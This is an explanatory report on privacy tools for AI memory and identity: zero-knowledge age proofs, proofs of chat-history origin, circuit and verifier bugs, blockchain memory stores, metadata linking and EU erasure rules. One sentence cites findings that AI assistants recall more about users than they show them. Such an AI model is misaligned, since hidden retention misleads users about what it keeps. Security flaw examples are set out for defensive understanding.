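A powerful graphics chip can take more than a minute to prove a language model's answer, but an ordinary phone takes about a second to prove that someone is over 18. In 2025, Google announced that it was adding this kind of age proof to Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and digital IDs, and named the dating app Bumble as a partner. In *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, Stapelberg (2025) announced that the underlying software, Longfellow, was free for others to use.

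The user is the prover here, so the private data can stay on the user's phone. When an AI service proves its own answer, the service has to read all the private data.

### How the phone proves an age

The check starts with a credential, a digital document that an authority has signed, such as a US state's digital driving licence. For each field, the authority hashes the contents together with a random number. It puts these hashes in a list, adds an expiry date and a public key that belongs to the user's phone, and signs the whole list. One field, "age_over_18", is either true or false.

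Without a zero-knowledge proof, the phone sends the website this field, its random number and the signed list. The site hashes the field and checks that the result is in the list. It doesn't learn the user's name or birth date, but it gets the same signature and phone key every time. Two sites can compare these to find out that they share a visitor, and the authority can work out who the visitor is.

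Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, describe the method behind Longfellow, which keeps the signed list on the phone. The phone proves that it has a list *M* and a random number *n* that meet four conditions:

- The authority's signature on *M* is valid.
- *M* contains the hash *H*(*n*, "age_over_18", true).
- *M* is valid today.
- The phone's security chip has signed the details of this session with the key named in *M*.

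The website learns which authority signed the credential and that the age field is true. The list, the random number, the signatures and the phone's key stay hidden.

The last condition prevents copying. Without it, one adult could give copies of their credential to thousands of teenagers, and the authority would struggle to find and cancel that credential because the proofs are anonymous. But the condition doesn't show who is holding the phone, so a child who can unlock a parent's phone may still pass the check.

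In the version that Frigo and shelat tested, the authority compares the person's birth date with a cut-off date when it issues the credential, and the phone only proves what the authority signed. People often describe the proof itself as making that comparison. To check whether someone was over 23, a site would need an authority that had signed that fact, or different proof software.

### Speed, size and availability

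On a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021, Frigo and shelat measured 1.17 seconds to make the proof and 0.68 seconds to check it. The credential could be up to 2,231 bytes long. The hash function processes the credential in 64-byte blocks, so one of the maximum length takes 35 blocks. Hashing is the slowest part to prove. In a separate test, proving a hash of 32 blocks took 0.52 seconds, while proving two signatures took 0.12 seconds.

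An earlier system for standard signed documents took between 61 and 160 seconds. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* explains that governments use signature methods that weren't designed for zero-knowledge proofs, and that replacing every existing ID would take years. Longfellow works with the IDs people already have. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Longfellow has since become over 20% faster.

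The paper reports a 291-kilobyte proof for a simplified test credential, so the proof for a real driving licence may differ in size. An independent comparison, eid-privacy's *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025), also gives a size of about 300 kilobytes. A phone can easily send a proof that small, whereas Sable's proof of a language model's calculation was nearly 500 times as large.

According to Google's *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond*, sites and apps can already use the over-18 proof on Android. The user needs a compatible digital ID, which many people still can't get. Biometric Update's *Google expands Wallet with digital IDs and age credentials in EU* reported that Google had recently launched IDs in Brazil, India, Taiwan and the UK, and planned to add Estonia, Ireland, Spain, France and Italy in summer 2026. Sparkasse, a German savings bank network with more than 50 million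 customers, is Google's first national partner for age credentials in the EU.

The proof is also optional for websites. Google's *Step 3*, the current guide for developers, first shows how to request ordinary ID fields such as a name, then adds the zero-knowledge proof as an extra step. Someone who proves their age with Google Wallet may therefore send more than a yes or no. The EU's age-check app includes Longfellow as an experimental feature. In August 2026, the digital rights group EFF reported that this feature worked only in a demonstration version, which ordinary users couldn't get.

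### Signed facts and ordinary memories

The same method could prove some facts in an AI memory, but only if a trusted party has signed them and a yes or no is enough. Few memories meet both conditions:

| Memory | Who could sign it | What an assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is over 18 | A government or bank | Yes or no |
| Takes lamotrigine | A hospital or pharmacy | The medicine and the dose |
| Hasn't told their employer about the epilepsy | Nobody | The fact itself |
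| Prefers gentle wording after a bereavement | Nobody | The fact and some of the background |

"Is over 18" has a fixed meaning, and a website has good reason to doubt a visitor who simply claims it. An AI memory such as "prefers gentle wording after a bereavement" is vague, may stop being true after a few months, and a model has often inferred it from the user's messages. The assistant needs information about the bereavement to choose its words, and it will do better if that includes who died. The user could provide this without a proof, because there is no reason to suspect them of lying about it.

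A memory service could sign its model's inferences, but the signature would only show where they came from. If the model had wrongly inferred a persistent cough from one question about a cough, signing that inference would not correct it and might make it look more official.

A yes or no can occasionally replace a sensitive memory. Suppose a user with epilepsy is considering a driving job, and a doctor signs a statement that they aren't currently fit to drive for a living. The assistant could then advise against the job without learning about the epilepsy. However, it couldn't explain how the rules on seizures apply to the user, or when they might be able to drive again. This also works only if the doctor foresaw the question.

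Somebody also has to program each new kind of statement. eid-privacy found that Longfellow's public tools offer no easy way to do this. Microsoft's Crescent, the other system in the comparison, is easier to adapt and sends smaller proofs, but it needs at least 500 megabytes of setup data. It also has to prepare each credential in advance, which took 20 seconds on a workstation for one format and 140 seconds for another.

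The proofs are more useful for controlling access to a service than for giving an assistant its memories. An AI company that has to keep children out could use the same check as a dating app, and would not need to store an ID or a birth date.

### Proving where a chat history came from

A user who moves to a new assistant may want to prove that their exported chat history is genuine. The file isn't proof, because anyone can edit it. The encrypted connection that delivered it doesn't help either. With TLS, the user's computer and the server share the keys that protect the data, so the user could fake a message that looks exactly like one from the server.

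Proofs about web sessions, often called zkTLS, solve this by bringing a third party into the connection. *DECO* (2019), an early design, gives the example of a student who uses a page on a university website to prove that they are over 18. The university doesn't have to change anything. In TLSNotary, another system of this kind, the third party is a notary, and a proof takes four steps:

1. The user's software and the notary connect to the chat service together. Neither can run the connection alone, and the service sees an ordinary visitor.
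2. The service sends the chat history. The user can read it, but the notary can't.
3. The notary signs a record of the session without seeing the text.
4. The user removes any private parts, or replaces them with a zero-knowledge proof about them, and gives the rest to the new assistant. The assistant's software checks the notary's signature and the chat service's certificate.

*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) warns that the recipient "must absolutely trust the Notary", since a notary who helped the user cheat could sign an invented history. The new assistant's company can avoid this risk by acting as the notary itself, but it then has to take part in the original download. *VET Your Agent* (2025) suggests using an independent organisation or dividing the role among several, and says this requires less trust than a TEE. That is true for privacy, because a dishonest notary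 still can't read the chats, but for authenticity a single notary's signing key is as critical as a chip's attestation key.

The proof only confirms what the old chat service sent, so the service has to be honest too. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants can recall more than they show their users, so a genuine export may well be incomplete.

The proof also has to show where a piece of text appears. A user can type "This user is a licensed doctor" into a chat, which makes the sentence part of a genuine history, and a careless proof could present it as something the service had recorded. Celi's *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy* describes a similar fault in zkLogin, which lets people authorise blockchain transactions by logging in to an ordinary website. zkLogin accepted login records in which the same field appeared twice, so one program could read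 a different value from the one in the proof. Celi reports that the developers plan to check the whole record in future.

Users rarely need such a proof to switch assistants, because the import tools that AI companies offer today accept pasted text. The proof would be more useful in a dispute over dangerous advice, because the user could show an expert that the service sent the advice while hiding the rest of the conversation. The expert would still not know which model wrote the advice.

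### How a false statement can pass

A proof only covers the equations its programmers wrote. Each equation is called a constraint, and together they form a circuit. If the programmers forget a constraint, a false statement can get a valid proof.

Suppose a circuit should prove that a secret age *x* is at least 18. Finite fields have no natural "greater than", so the circuit writes the difference as a binary number:

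*x* − 18 = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 64*b*₆.

If every *b* is 0 or 1, the right-hand side is between 0 and 127, and only ages from 18 to 145 work. The circuit therefore also requires *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 for each *b*, which is true only for 0 and 1. If the programmers leave out this requirement, a 15-year-old can set *b*₀ to −3 and the others to 0. Both sides are then −3, and the website gets a valid proof that the child is an adult. Ordinary testing might not reveal the mistake, because the official app always uses zeros and ones.

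This type of mistake is common. *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in SNARKs, a widely used family of short proofs, collected 141 vulnerabilities from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and several bug trackers. Missing constraints were the most frequent kind in circuits. The survey doesn't show what share of all systems have such a flaw. Veridise's *Lessons from the auditing trenches*, which draws on 100 of the company's audits, found that missing constraints were more likely than any other type of bug to be critical or high-severity.

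Longfellow had at least two flaws in its constraints. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), an audit from August of that year, lists 13 issues, including a serious one titled "mdoc attribute check can be bypassed" (mdoc is the credential format). Google's *Reviews* confirms that a constraint was too weak. David Cook of ISRG, a nonprofit that was writing its own version of Longfellow, found that another constraint was missing, which would have let users replace fields in their credential with their own values. That is a severe flaw in an age check. Google patched this second flaw on 17 October 2025, three and a half months after releasing the code.

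Both mistakes were in the circuit for ID documents. A panel of experts assembled by the company Ligero (2025) concluded that Longfellow's proof method had all the properties it needed. Frigo and colleagues also say that the reviews found no problem with the method. But a website depends on the circuit as much as on the proof method.

A correct circuit doesn't help if the software that checks the proofs is faulty. In 2025, the Solana blockchain had two such faults in its ZK ElGamal program, which checks proofs for confidential transfers that hide the amount sent. The program should derive its random challenges by hashing everything the prover sends, but it left some values out of the hash, so a prover could choose those values after seeing the challenge.

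A researcher reported the first fault on 16 April. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have created unlimited tokens of the affected type or withdrawn them from any account. The program had already been audited. Most of the network installed a patch within about two days.

On 10 June, a researcher from the company zkSecurity reported the second fault, which was similar. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) says this one could also have let an attacker create unlimited tokens or drain someone's confidential balance. Engineers switched off confidential transfers the next day and the whole proof program on 19 June. The foundation knows of no attack that used either fault, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* shows the fix was one line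 of code.

Restoring trust took much longer. Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025), an audit of the repaired code, found no high- or medium-severity flaws. But confidential transfers returned only on 17 June 2026, according to Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year Long Security Pause*.

In April 2026, auditors at Trail of Bits demonstrated the same danger with a different Google program. Google had published a zero-knowledge proof that it had an unusually efficient way to break a common type of encryption with a quantum computer. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the auditors used bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of an even better result without having found a better method. The bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them.

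All these faults harm the party that relies on the proof. They don't reveal the prover's data, whereas a broken TEE can expose everything inside it. This is an advantage for a user who wants to keep a diagnosis private. However, the Longfellow audit also noted that the time the phone takes to prepare a proof might reveal hidden values, though it rated this possible leak as low severity.

### What a valid proof still reveals

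Even a perfect proof reveals that someone asked for it and when. The website sees the user's internet address and, if they have logged in, their account. Longfellow also reveals who issued the credential. Frigo and shelat say a later version could hide this by proving only that the issuer is on an approved list. Celi warns that the site, the issuer and the user's location can together identify someone.

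EFF and the age-check industry disagree about whether the issuer can follow users around the web. In August 2026, EFF warned that issuers could track every use of a credential. The industry association AVPA replied that a well-designed system prevents this. The answer depends on the method:

| What the phone sends | Can two sites link the same person? | Can a site and the issuer do so together? |
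|---|---|---|
| The signed list and one field | Yes | Yes |
| A one-time token | No | Yes |
| A Longfellow proof | No | No |

One-time tokens are vouchers that an issuer produces in batches, each stating that the holder is over 18. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that they don't protect users from the issuer, which can recognise a token it made. EFF's warning applies to systems like this. Longfellow avoids the problem because the site receives nothing that the issuer could recognise. The table covers only what the phone sends, and an account name or internet address can still link two visits.

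The wallet app also receives the identity of each site that requests a proof of age. Google's *Online Acceptance of Digital Credentials* requires sites to register with Google, which signs their certificates. The wallet uses the certificate to show the user who wants the information. Users therefore rely on the wallet not to keep or share a history of these requests. If someone proved their age to an epilepsy forum and then to a seizure-tracking app, that history would hint at the diagnosis, even though each proof showed only that they were over 18. A system that recorded its proofs on a public ledger could expose the same history to everyone.

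Repeated questions can reveal much more. As Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* notes, quoting EFF, zero-knowledge proofs don't limit what a site asks for or how often. Suppose a site can choose any cut-off and knows that a logged-in user is between 18 and 81. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so six questions are enough to find the user's age among the 64 possible ones, and 15 to find the exact birth date. Google Wallet makes this difficult, because a site can only ask about fields that the issuer has signed.

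A memory store that answered any yes-or-no question would have no such protection. An app could identify one medicine in a list of 1,000 with ten questions, without fetching any of the user's memory. The store would have to limit the questions each app can ask, taking earlier answers into account.

Users can refuse to answer, but a refusal can be revealing too. If a company hiring drivers asked applicants to prove they had no condition that affects driving, the user with epilepsy couldn't produce the proof, and the company would probably guess why.

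## SealedMind, Enclave and Anuma: memory stores that use a blockchain

Several projects that advertise "on-chain" AI memory keep the memories in other kinds of storage and use the blockchain to hold references to them, permissions, activity logs or payments. Encryption protects the text, so its privacy depends mainly on who can get the key.

SealedMind and Enclave are small projects on 0G, a network that offers a blockchain, storage spread over many operators' machines, and models that run in TEEs. Enclave's developers call it "currently a hackathon project". SealedMind is somewhat further along, with programs on 0G's main blockchain, software packages for other developers and two partner projects. But its add-on for 0G's own memory software is a "pre-release" that the team built for a hackathon in May 2026.

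Anuma is a consumer chat app from the blockchain company ZetaChain. ZetaChain counted 217,797 Anuma accounts in August 2026, though not everyone with an account still uses the app.

### Two ways to make a key

A crypto wallet is an app that holds a secret key and signs messages with it. The wallet's address, which works like an account number, is public, but only the wallet can produce its signatures. A memory app can ask the wallet to sign a fixed message *m* and turn the signature into an encryption key:

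*k* = KDF(Sign(*s*, *m*)).

Here *s* is the wallet's secret key, and KDF is a standard function for deriving one secret from another. If the wallet always produces the same signature for *m*, *k* is always the same too. The user can then read the memory on any device that has the wallet, and no company needs to store *k*. SealedMind advertises a key derived from a wallet signature and says this leaves its server "mathematically blind" to the text.

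Enclave's published code makes the key from other ingredients:

*k* = *H*(server's secret key, chat ID).

The user's wallet is not involved in this. The operator has the server's secret key, and the server gets the chat ID whenever someone saves or recovers a chat, so the operator can read every saved chat.

SealedMind therefore looks much more private than Enclave. However, its own documentation describes a server that handles readable text.

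### SealedMind: the server sees the note first

Suppose the user saves the note about the epilepsy in SealedMind's hosted service. In an example from SealedMind's developer guide, a program sends the service the readable sentence "User prefers vegetarian meals", using an ordinary access key and no wallet signature. The server then extracts facts from the text, computes embeddings and encrypts the result, although the same guide promises that the company's server never sees plain text.

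The server runs on Railway, a conventional hosting company. It uploads the encrypted note to 0G's storage network, where SealedMind says it "lives permanently", and writes a reference to the blockchain. When the user asks about the driving job, the server finds the note and sends its text to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model running in an Intel TDX machine. SealedMind's operator could read the note when it arrives and at every retrieval, because the TEE protects it only after the server sends it there. Even then, the protection is weak if the machine's owner has physical access to it.

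SealedMind also offers an assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and recalls memories during a conversation. Anthropic receives the recalled memories, which conflicts with SealedMind's promise that plain text never exists outside the TEE.

The add-on comes closer to what SealedMind advertises. It keeps the master key only in the working memory of the computer that runs it, so someone who runs it at home doesn't have to give the key to an outside operator. They also have to run a separate storage program and keep enough in a wallet to pay for uploads, which is a lot to ask of most people.

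### Enclave: an archive that the operator can open

Enclave sends each message in plain text to its own server, which forwards it to a model in a TEE. When the user clicks "Save to 0G", the server encrypts the whole chat and uploads it, and the user's wallet signs a blockchain entry. The user can reopen the saved chat, but Enclave doesn't feed it back to the model, so the saved chat is more of an archive than a memory.

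The developers plan to move encryption into the browser so that "even the application operator cannot read saved conversations", which implies that the operator can read them now. The server's secret key is also a single point of failure. If the operator lost it or shut the service down, users couldn't decrypt their own chats, even though the files and blockchain entries would still exist.

Each blockchain entry includes a hash of the unencrypted chat, without the secret random number that a proper commitment would have. Most conversations are too long to guess, but someone who already had an exact copy of the saved data could hash it and find out which wallet saved it.

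In their list of plans, Enclave's developers also suggest letting people recover chats on a new device by deriving the keys from data on the blockchain, such as that same hash. This is more worrying, because if the key depended only on public data, anybody could compute it. The design would have to add a secret from the user's wallet.

### Anuma: from "can't" to "may"

When Anuma (2026) announced its app in January, it promised to encrypt memory on the user's device with "keys only you hold", so that the company couldn't read it. Anuma now says that conversations, memories and files are not end-to-end encrypted, and that the company and its service providers may access them for operation, safety and legal compliance.

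Older descriptions are still online. A page on how the app hides personal details refers to a "key you alone hold", and Anuma's developer guide *useEncryption* explains how to derive a key from a wallet signature and keep it only in working memory. The older descriptions and the newer statement could both be true if the app encrypts data on the device with the user's key but protects backups differently. The newer statement is the better guide for users because it describes what the company may do with their data.

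Anuma doesn't appear to have explained the change. One likely reason is Nearby, a feature for meeting people with similar interests, which launched the day after the new policy took effect. Anuma's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the matching runs on servers Anuma controls, and those servers need the memories in a usable form. According to Anuma's *Frequently asked questions*, new memories are shared with Nearby by default when it is in public mode. A user in that mode would have to make the note about the epilepsy private to stop it from being shared.

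The note itself is stored in a database on the user's device, with a backup on Anuma's servers unless the user turns backups off. Anuma's *AI that is private by default* says that timestamps and model names stay readable. When the user asks about the driving job, Anuma sends the question and any relevant memories to the company that runs the chosen model. An optional filter replaces details such as email addresses and card numbers, but not diagnoses.

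None of this requires a blockchain. ZetaChain gives every account a wallet and has announced six uses for its token, including memory, permissions and payments. In August, people could lock up tokens to earn AI credits, but the other five uses, including memory, were not yet live.

| | SealedMind (hosted) | Enclave | Anuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where encryption happens | SealedMind's server | Enclave's server | The user's device, with a separate backup |
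| Who can read the text | The user and the operator | The user and the operator | The user, Anuma and its service providers |
| Where the encrypted text is | 0G's storage network | 0G's storage network | The user's device and Anuma's servers |
| What is on-chain | References, category names, permissions and a log of operations | Hash of the chat, reference, time and model name | Locked tokens, but no memories |
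| Where the model gets readable text | In a TEE, by way of the server | In a TEE, by way of the server | At the chosen model's provider |

### What the ledger reveals without the text

SealedMind puts the most data on-chain. For each memory vault, it records the number of memories, the names of the categories (such as "health", "finance" and "relationships") and the wallets that may read them. Whenever the user saves a memory, recalls one or chats, the server adds a log entry with the vault's number, the type of operation and a storage reference. A token on the blockchain links the vault to its owner's wallet.

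If the entry for a recall refers to the memory that the search fetched, SealedMind publishes its users' access patterns, and anyone with a browser could look them up. MemTrust uses decoys to hide such patterns even from a single cloud company.

Suppose the user with epilepsy has a SealedMind vault, and the following records are public:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 21:40 | Wallet A pays wallet B $14 |
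| 3 March, 09:15 | Wallet A lets wallet C read "health" until 2 April |
| 4–20 March, about 08:00 every day | Recall from wallet A's vault, always with the same reference |
| 21 March, 02:10, 02:25 and 03:05 | Chats using wallet A's vault |

Wallet B belongs to a colleague who split a dinner bill with the user, so the colleague knows whose wallet A is. Wallet C belongs to an epilepsy clinic, which gives the address on its website. Without decrypting anything, the colleague now has good reason to think that the user is a patient there, although the user hasn't told anyone at work. The recalls at eight every morning suggest a routine, perhaps taking medicine, and the chats on 21 March suggest a bad night.

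Timing can identify a wallet even without a payment. Suppose a service has 200,000 users, and each makes ten log entries a day at random times over 16 waking hours, or 960 minutes. The chance that a particular user has an entry in a particular minute is about 10/960, or 1 in 96. If the colleague sees the user consult the assistant on three occasions and notes the minute each time, the expected number of other users who match all three is

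200,000 × (1/96)³ ≈ 0.23.

The wallet that fits is therefore probably the right one. Real people keep similar hours, and entries can reach the blockchain late, so the colleague might need a few more observations. There is plenty of time to make them, because the old entries stay public.

Enclave reveals less, because it writes an entry only when the user saves a chat. Anuma users who never lock tokens may leave no trace on the blockchain. Those who lock 80,000 tokens to get the Pro plan for free reveal that they probably use Anuma and roughly how many of these tokens they own.

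Using a new wallet for each purpose would help, but people often fund their wallets from the same account, which links them again.

### Losing the wallet, or having it stolen

If only the wallet can produce the key, losing the wallet means losing the memory. EthMem, a similar project, says on its website, *Your AI Memory, Your Data, Your Control*, that users are responsible for their own keys and that easier recovery methods are still in development. Mneme, which keeps encrypted memory on the user's own disk, shows a 24-word recovery phrase once, at the start. Anyone who finds a written copy of the phrase can presumably recover the memory too.

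Theft is worse than loss in one respect, because the user may not notice it. A thief who copies the wallet's secret key gets the memories along with the money. If the memory key *k* is derived from a signature, a fake website may only need to get the user to sign the same fixed message once. Its operator can then derive *k* and keep it. The user can't cancel *k* like a password. They would have to encrypt everything again under a new key, and the stolen key would still open any old copies in permanent storage.

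A second secret reduces this risk. Cenotaph's *Threat model* describes a vault that needs a passkey as well as the wallet, and a passkey doesn't work on a fake site with a different web address. Neither secret protects the user from malicious software on their own device. The *Threat model* for Keypsafe, another encrypted storage project, lists its mitigations for that case as "None."

Anuma avoids most of these difficulties by creating a wallet tied to the user's login, so users don't need to know that they have one. Its developer guide shows how such a wallet can sign without asking the user. This is convenient, but it lets the app derive the key at any time, and users have to trust that no future version of the app will send the key anywhere. Deleting the account also deletes the wallet, and signing up again creates a different one.

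Dividing control among several people or devices is a compromise. Communications of the ACM's *Security Principles for Designing an Unhackable Crypto Wallet* recommends threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of participants. A memory store could let any two of three relatives restore access. Those two could also read the memory together, so the user would have to choose relatives they wouldn't mind telling about the epilepsy.

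### Revoking access

Each SealedMind permission covers one category for a limited time. In the developer guide's example, a patient lets a doctor's assistant read the "fitness" category for 30 days, then revokes the permission. The service refuses the assistant's next request.

As with any memory store, revoking permission doesn't affect data the assistant has already copied, for example into the clinic's records. According to Anuma's policy, some changes to privacy settings also don't remove content that others have already copied. The blockchain keeps the original permission alongside the revocation, so everyone can still see that the patient once shared fitness data with that doctor.

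The refusal depends on SealedMind's server, which looks up the permission on the blockchain and decides whether to release the text. A dishonest operator could ignore the result. SealedMind could avoid this by encrypting the category for the doctor's own key, but revoking access would mean re-encrypting it with a new key. The doctor could still read any old ciphertext they had saved.

### Which benefits need a blockchain?

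Supporters of on-chain memory don't want users to depend on a single company. In a sponsored article, ZetaChain argues that a memory no company owns would end lock-in, because a provider couldn't hold on to users' data. One wallet would identify the user to every assistant, so they could use the same memory with each one. Permissions could be specific, such as letting a tax assistant see last year's receipts once, and a public record would make it hard for anyone to secretly change those permissions. Programs could pay each other small sums automatically, and people could earn money when others used what they chose to share.

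NEAR AI, another blockchain project, would combine payments with TEEs so that developers could charge for a model without revealing it and users could send it private data. SealedMind's developers object that a company's promise not to read people's data is only a policy. This criticism is fair, as Anuma's change of policy illustrates.

Users can avoid relying on a single storage owner by keeping encrypted copies with two unrelated companies. Anuma's *Overview* of its developer tools already lists backups to Google Drive, Dropbox and iCloud. MNEMOS, a small project that derives the key from a wallet signature and encrypts memories in the browser, uses an ordinary Postgres database. The company that runs such a database can see when someone reads or writes, but the public can't. SealedMind and Enclave each depend on a server run by one operator, even though their storage is decentralised.

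A signed log provides most of the protection needed to make permissions tamper-evident. The user's device signs each permission together with the hash of the previous entry, so the storage company can't invent an entry or change an old one without detection. The company could still hide the latest entries, or show the user and the doctor different versions of the log. A blockchain prevents that because everyone sees the same record, which would be useful if the user and the doctor disagreed about whether the doctor had permission on a certain day.

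But the service doesn't have to publish every entry for this. It could combine all its users' logs in one hash tree and publish only the root once a day. With 200,000 users, each would need 18 hashes of 32 bytes, or 576 bytes, to check that their log was included. The service would publish 365 entries a year, while SealedMind would publish 730 million if it had as many users and each made ten operations a day. The daily root could go on a blockchain or in a public log run by an outside company, like the one Cloudflare keeps for WhatsApp.

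Both kinds of log record only what the software reports. SealedMind says that its add-on logs an access only when it has a real attestation from the TEE. An operator could read memories directly on the hosted server without leaving an entry.

*Portability* depends on whether the new assistant can read the old one's files. An app that doesn't support SealedMind can't use a token that points to a SealedMind vault, and an app with a different embedding model would have to recompute all the embeddings from the plain text. A key pair can identify a user without a blockchain. Anuma can already import chat histories from the files that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok export.

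Blockchains are more useful for payment. Without a bank, a shared ledger can stop someone from promising the same money to two people, which a signed log can't do. That could suit programs that pay many strangers a fraction of a cent each. Most people who want a private assistant can pay by card, though, and Anuma's *Full Documentation for LLMs* lists ordinary subscriptions from $9.99 a month.

A public payment for every use of a memory would give observers another set of records. *zkAPI Turns Private API Billing Into a Proof and Settlement Test* (Smith, 2026) describes an experimental Ethereum project that uses zero-knowledge proofs to let users pay for online services without a lasting identity, although some metadata would remain visible.

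SealedMind also lists being able to sell a vault as a benefit. The ledger can show who owns the token, but the new owner's wallet can't derive the old owner's key, so the data need a separate, secure handover. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for this handover that can use TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs. A seller who has already read the memories can still keep a copy. There may be a market for the memory of a successful trading bot, which is what SealedMind's partner Daimon has in mind, but very few people will want to sell a record of their own health.

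## The European guidelines on blockchains and the right to erasure

EU law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, which is hard to honour on a blockchain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft advice on this conflict in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) mainly advise keeping personal data off the blockchain. A service that has to record something there should record a value that becomes meaningless once the service deletes the data it keeps elsewhere.

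The guidelines don't mention AI memory, but they apply to all personal data, including a note about someone's epilepsy. They set out how the authorities that enforce the GDPR interpret it, but they aren't law, and a court could disagree.

### Why deletion and blockchains conflict

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can demand that an organisation delete their personal data when, for example, it no longer needs the data, had no right to use them, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions include records that the organisation must keep by law. The organisation must also delete personal data that have served their purpose, even if nobody asks.

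Suppose a memory service writes the note about the epilepsy to a public blockchain, and the user later asks to have it deleted. Thousands of computers, called nodes, may hold a copy of the chain. If one operator removes the note, the other nodes can detect that data is missing. All the operators would have to agree on the change and apply it to their own copies. The EDPB notes that even then the original data might still exist somewhere.

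The EDPB's rule, which it had already applied to ChatGPT in 2024, is that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The service chose to use a blockchain, and the GDPR requires it to plan for deletion before it collects any data. If it didn't, the EDPB says the service may have to delete the whole blockchain.

In the EDPB's view, neither a company's choice of technology nor a person's consent can restrict the right to erasure, so terms of service that call on-chain entries permanent wouldn't protect the company. Relying on consent makes the rules stricter, because the user can withdraw it at any time and the company must then delete or anonymize the data. This matters for AI memory that includes health data, which companies usually need explicit consent to use.

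The EDPB allows readable personal data on a public blockchain only if the purpose requires the data to be publicly accessible for as long as the chain exists, and only after a risk assessment. An AI memory is unlikely to meet the first condition.

### Four ways to put the diagnosis on-chain

A service could record the diagnosis as plain text, as encrypted text, as a keyed hash or as a commitment. Each leaves something different behind after a deletion request:

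| Form on-chain | What stays on the chain | What the service has to erase off-chain | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The readable diagnosis | Nothing it erases there would help | Personal data, "strongly discouraged" |
| Encrypted text | Scrambled text that the key would open | Every copy of the key, and the readable note | Still personal data, not advisable |
| Keyed hash | A fingerprint that someone with the note and the key could match | The note and the key | Still personal data, but better than the contents |
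| Perfectly hiding commitment | A number that fits every possible diagnosis | The note and the random number used with it | Useless once both are gone |

The EDPB's advice on hashes isn't entirely consistent. It recommends a keyed hash as one of the better ways to prove that a piece of data existed, but later advises against recording "hashed data" on a blockchain. The warning may be about ordinary hashes, which anyone who guesses the data can recompute. The EDPB generally considers those too weak for personal data on a public blockchain. This is a problem for Enclave, whose entries include an ordinary hash for each saved chat.

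A *perfectly hiding* commitment offers the strongest protection. Suppose the number *m* stands for a diagnosis (1 for epilepsy, 2 for migraine, 3 for asthma and so on up to 11), and *r* is a secret random number from 0 to 10. The service publishes

*c* = 2^*m* × 3^*r* (remainder after division by 23).

For epilepsy and *r* = 5, this is 2 × 243 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3. Migraine with *r* = 9 and asthma with *r* = 2 also give 3. Each of the 11 diagnoses has exactly one *r* that gives 3, so someone who sees only the 3 learns nothing about the diagnosis, however much computing power they have. Real systems use the same idea with far larger numbers.

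While the service still has the note and *r*, it can match the commitment to the user, so the commitment is presumably personal data too. The EDPB says that once both are deleted, nobody can recover or recognise the original note. It doesn't say outright that the commitment then stops being personal data, but it would be hard to argue otherwise, because the commitment is equally consistent with every possible diagnosis.

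The rest of the blockchain entry is a bigger problem, because it shows a wallet address and a time even if the commitment is perfect. The EDPB counts a wallet address as personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person. Its solution is for the service to erase the off-chain data that link the two. This works as long as nobody else knows whose wallet it is. A colleague who learned the address when splitting a dinner bill, for example, could still make the link after the erasure.

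### Does destroying the key count as deletion?

Some memory stores, such as MemTrust, delete a record by destroying its key. The EDPB accepts that this makes encrypted data unreadable, but only if nobody obtained the key earlier or breaks the cipher later. It doesn't say that the encrypted data then stops being personal data. Whether it does may depend on the EDPB's separate guidelines on anonymisation, which it issued for consultation at the same time, according to MLex's *Guidelines on anonymization, AI web scraping, blockchain adopted by EDPB* (2026).

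A user can rarely be sure that a key never leaked, for instance to a dishonest host before the operator installed a patch.

A service can't permanently destroy a key derived from a wallet signature, because the wallet can recreate it at any time. To make a memory permanently unreadable, the user would have to destroy the wallet, and would lose every other memory and any money in it. The service could instead encrypt each memory with its own random key, then encrypt that key with the wallet-derived one. But it would have to store the encrypted keys somewhere it could delete them, because the wallet could always decrypt keys kept in permanent storage.

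The cipher also has to last. The EDPB warns that even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time" if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. Epilepsy can affect someone's job or insurance for decades. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke the cipher or found a copy of the key, the chance that it happened within 50 years would be

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%.

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure, but even a small yearly risk adds up when the data are permanent.

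An operator who keeps an encrypted note on an ordinary disk can destroy the key immediately and overwrite the file later. If the note is on a blockchain, nobody can overwrite it, so destroying the key is the only option. Moving the encrypted note to a separate storage network doesn't help if that network is also permanent, which is how SealedMind describes 0G's.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

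On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, through tests of unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the encryption methods used online. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. They don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies told the US government and brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

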